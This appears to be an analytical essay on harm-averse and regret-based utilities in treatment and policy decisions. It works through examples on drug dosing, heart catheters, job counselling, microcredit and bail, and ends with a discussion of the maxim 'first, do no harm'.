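The first term is linear in the dose, and the second makes each extra milligram help less than the one before. Between 10 and 30 milligrams, f(a) is [a³ − 1.5(a − 10)³]/900. The coefficients are random: θ₁ has a mean of 0.937 and a variance of 0.03, and θ₂ has a mean of −1.156 and a variance of 0.10. The last term, ε₀, stands for everything else that affects the patient's symptoms.

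The average improvement peaks at 10.4 points with a dose of 19.3 milligrams, so an agent with a standard utility would prescribe that. An agent with a harm aversion of 100 would prescribe 17.3 milligrams. Richens and colleagues report that reducing the dose from 19.3 milligrams can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing 2 per cent of the drug's effect, or halve the harm while losing 0.2 per cent. By their formula, the 90 per cent cut requires a dose of about 16.3 milligrams, while 17.3 milligrams reduces harm by roughly three quarters and the effect by just under 1 per cent.

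These percentages look impressive partly because the initial harm was so small. Under the model, about four patients in a thousand would do worse at 19.3 milligrams than with no drug, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points per patient. Lowering the dose to 17.3 milligrams avoids 0.004 points of harm but gives up 0.09 points of average improvement. An agent would choose the lower of these two doses only if its harm aversion was above about 23. Richens and colleagues consider a large value appropriate because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. But an agent with a standard utility that subtracted 0.09 points per milligram, say for side effects, would also choose 17.3.

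The figures for harm come from the fitted model, not from the trials. The model assumes that ε₀ is the same at every dose, so it cancels when we subtract Y(0) from Y(a), and a patient can be worse off with the drug only if their coefficients are unusual. If ε₀ instead had a standard deviation of 10 points and took an independent value at each dose, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams would be about 2 points, and an agent with a harm aversion of 100 would give no drug. No trial could distinguish this model from one with a shared ε₀ of the same standard deviation, because the spread of outcomes at any one dose would be the same. Treating the random coefficients as differences between patients is a further assumption, because in a meta-analysis such coefficients usually describe how the average curve varies from trial to trial.

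The same difficulty affects Richens and colleagues' example of how a risk-averse agent can go wrong when its environment changes. They add a noise term, η(10 − 0.5a), which makes symptoms vary a lot among untreated patients and less among those on higher doses. They say that a risk-averse agent would then choose a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average. This seems to hold only if one shared source produces all the noise that depends on the dose. Expected harm is then about 0.14 points at the risk-averse dose of 17.3 milligrams and 0.10 at 19.3 milligrams, the dose with the best average. If η is independent of the other terms, as their equation is most naturally read, the risk-averse dose is less harmful, with expected harm of about 0.63 points compared with 0.87.

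### When to use a heart catheter

Right heart catheterisation is a diagnostic procedure in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The results can lead to life-saving treatment, but a controversial 1996 study found that the procedure raised mortality on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the study's data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter. They estimate that the procedure raises the death rate within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors did not assign the catheter at random, so this estimate relies on ignorability given the recorded health and social characteristics. If doctors chose the catheter for patients who looked sicker than their records suggest, the true effect would be less harmful than the estimate.

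The utility gives a life saved a weight of 1 and a death caused by the catheter a weight of r, which Ben-Michael and colleagues vary from 0.5 to 2. The data don't identify the share of patients harmed, so they choose policies by their worst case. In one version, they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with never using the catheter. In the other, they minimize the largest possible regret, which is how far a policy could fall short of the best one available to a doctor who knew the true share of harmed patients in every group.

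With r = 2 and no restriction on the form of the policy, both versions reduce to simple rules about survival rates. When a group's survival rates with and without the catheter add up to at least 100 per cent, a doctor who compares each policy with never using the catheter should use it only if it at least halves the death rate. A doctor who minimizes regret should use it if it cuts the death rate by at least a third. If the survival rates add up to less than 100 per cent, the first doctor requires the survival rate to double, and the second requires it to rise by half. For example, if the catheter lowered a group's death rate from 40 to 24 per cent, only the second doctor would use it.

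Ben-Michael and colleagues first consider policies based on a patient's predicted chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. Each policy recommends the catheter for patients whose predicted chance is below a cut-off. With r = 1, which amounts to a standard utility, the cut-off is 50 per cent for patients without an order, and no patient with an order gets the catheter. As r rises, the cut-off falls. If the comparison is with never using the catheter, it falls until no patient gets one, but if the doctor minimizes regret, some patients with a low predicted chance still get one at r = 2. With r below 1, the policies recommend the catheter for more patients. At the extreme, the policy meant to avoid missing a useful catheter recommends one for almost everybody without an order and for most patients with an order, although the catheter lowers survival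 on average in many of these groups.

They then fit small decision trees to ten clinical variables and work out what could happen to patients under each policy:

| Policy | Patients it might harm, at most | Patients it might fail to help |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| catheter for almost everyone | 30% | almost none |
| equal weights, r = 1 | 6% | just over 18% |
| catheter for almost no one | almost none | up to 25% |

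The weight on caused deaths changes the recommended action here. It also increases expected deaths, as Sarvet and Stensrud said such weights would. Expected mortality is higher when almost no one gets the catheter than under equal weights, and it is highest when nearly everyone gets it. A hospital that moved from r = 1 towards r = 2 would accept some extra deaths to lower an upper limit on harm.

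### Job counselling without a decision rule

Kallus found that moving French job-seekers from private to public counselling must harm some of them, even though the average effect is slightly positive. Kallus specifies no utility and recommends no action, but proposes that such a finding should prompt further work on who loses and how to help them. That work could naturally start with people whose recorded characteristics predict a loss.

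Whether the finding should change a decision depends on whether the official can assign each person to a programme. If so, the lower limit adds nothing to a standard utility. But sometimes there is money for only one contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching to public counselling raises the chance of a job by 5 points for 60 per cent of people and lowers it by 6 points for the other 40 per cent. The average gain is 0.6 points, so an official with a standard utility would switch. But at least 2.4 per cent of people would lose a job they would otherwise have found. An official who gives a job lost through the switch more than 1.25 times the weight of a job gained should refuse, whatever the joint distribution.

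The same method has produced larger numbers elsewhere. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) sets limits on the share of people whose business profits fell because of microcredit, small loans to people whom banks seldom serve. Covariates raise the lower limit from 0.8 to 24.9 per cent in Egypt, but only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent in Bosnia. The upper limit in Egypt is still 82.8 per cent, so a lender weighing losses against gains would know that microcredit lowered profits for many people but would have little idea whether it did so for most.

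### Bail and the effect of bail

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The score predicts how likely the person is to commit a crime or miss a court date if released. Imai and colleagues object that it does not measure how much bail would help. One man might have a 30 per cent chance of rearrest if released and 28 per cent with cash bail, while another has chances of 20 and 5 per cent. The first man has the higher risk score, but bail would reduce the second man's chance of rearrest far more.

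Their alternative, the triage score, is a set of four probabilities, one for each principal stratum. They call people "safe" if they would not be rearrested either way, "preventable" if only bail would stop a rearrest, "backlash" if only bail would lead to one, and "hopeless" if they would be rearrested either way. The score, combined with a utility for each decision in each stratum, gives a recommendation. Imai and colleagues assume an additive utility, which requires only the rearrest rates under each decision, and use it to evaluate judges' decisions in a trial. They don't construct a triage score for any court.

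The trial took place in four Utah counties and covered 9,855 cases. A lottery determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Judges released 18 per cent of people without cash bail when they didn't see the assessment and 24 per cent when they did. The assessment recommended release for about two thirds.

Imai and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a crime by someone released, a cost of k to a crime by someone given bail, and a cost of c to bail itself. The judge feels a regret of r after imposing bail on someone who would have committed no crime if released, and a regret of rk after releasing someone who would have committed none under bail. Let q₀ and q₁ be the rearrest rates with release and with bail. Adding up the terms shows that the judge should impose bail when

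q₀ − kq₁ > [c + r(1 − k)]/(1 + r).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on regret. Regret only changes the threshold on the right, which we can think of as the effective cost of bail. For c = 0.1 and the four levels of regret in the study, it is:

| Cost of a crime under bail, k | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
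| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The top row shows the risk-score approach, which ignores q₁. If there is no regret, the judge imposes bail on anyone whose chance of rearrest if released is above 10 per cent, which includes both men. In the bottom row, a crime is equally bad under either decision, so the judge compares the two rearrest rates. The judge releases the first man, for whom the difference is 2 percentage points, and imposes bail on the second, for whom it is 15. This comparison is most of what the triage score adds to a risk score, and a standard utility can include it too.

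Regret makes bail less attractive when c is below 1 − k and more attractive when c is above it, because the judge also regrets releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. Since there are only two decisions, the judge could get the same recommendations from a standard utility with a different cost of bail, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. Counterfactual terms would matter more if the judge could choose between low bail, high bail and detention, but their main analysis doesn't separate these options.

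The main results compare judges who saw the assessment with judges who didn't, over a range of values for c, k and r. The higher the cost of bail, the more often the data favour showing judges the assessment, because the assessment makes them more lenient. A small amount of regret generally has the same effect, which weakens as regret grows. Raising k also tends to favour the assessment, but does the opposite when the outcome is violent crime and there is no regret. For many combinations of values, the data favour neither group of judges. Imai and colleagues also estimate the best simple policy for each combination. When the outcome is missing a court date and regret is 0.1, raising k from zero leads to much less cash bail. The recommended action therefore depends on the values chosen, and Imai and colleagues leave that choice to courts.

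Comparing the two groups of judges requires few assumptions. The lottery makes the arms of the trial comparable, so we can average the equivalent standard utility over each arm and compare the results. We must also assume that seeing the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is plausible because there was no hearing where a defendant could have learned of the assessment.

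Finding the best policy also requires ignorability. The Utah judges decided from written files, and Imai and colleagues obtained those files, including police officers' accounts of the arrests, which they summarized with a language model. This makes ignorability much more plausible than it is with most court data. The weakest point may be the criminal-history searches that judges could run online, if the researchers' records don't fully capture them.

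### What "first, do no harm" asks of a doctor

Many papers on asymmetric utility appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Jonas Mikhaeil, Gelman's co-author on the roulette example, argues in the blog post *The Application Matters* (2026) that the maxim doesn't support the utility. The maxim is not in the Hippocratic Oath or any other Hippocratic text. In 2005 Cedric Smith traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. It therefore has no accompanying body of ethical writing that might explain how to apply it. The physician Louis Lasagna pointed out that, taken literally, it would rule out almost all treatment, since only useless remedies are certain to do no harm. Supporters of asymmetric utility don't take it literally either, so they need some other source for what it means and for how much more a caused death should count.

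A similar phrase does occur in the Hippocratic *Epidemics*, which tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". The passage describes medicine as a craft involving the disease, the patient and the physician, and Mikhaeil reads it as a statement about the physician's character and duties towards each patient. The bioethicist Lynn Jansen explains that the second half of the phrase is needed because a physician might think an action would improve a patient's life overall while damaging their health, and the profession forbids acting on that thought. On this reading, the phrase limits what physicians may do in their professional role and does not assign weights to deaths.

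Mikhaeil adds that patients should help weigh the benefits and risks of their own treatment. By contrast, a committee that included the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson wrote in 1835 that statisticians must first "lose sight of the man taken in isolation". Mikhaeil concludes that statisticians should estimate benefits and risks more accurately, leave treatment decisions to patients and doctors, and put more effort into unequal access to care. Modern medical oaths, such as those taken at Weill Cornell in 2005 and by Harvard's class of 2019, emphasize justice, although Mikhaeil admits that the examples are selective.

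The history is a good reason not to treat the maxim as settling the matter. It doesn't show that asymmetric weights are wrong, because someone can think killing is worse than letting die without relying on Hippocrates. The appeal to the doctor-patient relationship also has limits. A health service deciding which of two drugs to buy is choosing for thousands of people it will never meet, and it has to compare the deaths each drug prevents with the deaths that drug causes.

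In reply to the roulette example, Koch and colleagues say that a utility represents a particular decision-maker's preferences in a particular setting. An earlier version of their paper, which Mikhaeil quotes, said that a physician might reasonably prefer standard care to a treatment with better average results, in keeping with "do no harm". The August 2026 version makes this point using the example of the judge who prefers release to bail. It adds that people in the same setting may also have different utilities, for ethical, clinical or practical reasons.

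This reply supports the freedom to hold an asymmetric utility, but it weakens the argument from the maxim. If the right weights vary from one doctor to the next, a principle that is supposed to bind all doctors can't justify them. The reply also doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Richens and colleagues measure harm by the patient's own utility but let the agent choose how harm-averse to be, and Ben-Michael and colleagues let the policy-maker choose the weight on caused deaths.

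A commenter on Mikhaeil's post suggested that asymmetric utility resembles omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act. If a vaccine kills a few people and saves many more, people who didn't know which group they would be in would choose to have it, so the commenter asks why anyone should endorse a rule against it. The argument is strong when everyone faces the same risks and wants only to survive, but weaker for a patient who dreads being killed by a treatment more than dying of the disease. That patient can refuse the treatment after hearing the risks, whereas a hospital policy based on the same dread would also withhold the treatment from patients who don't share it.
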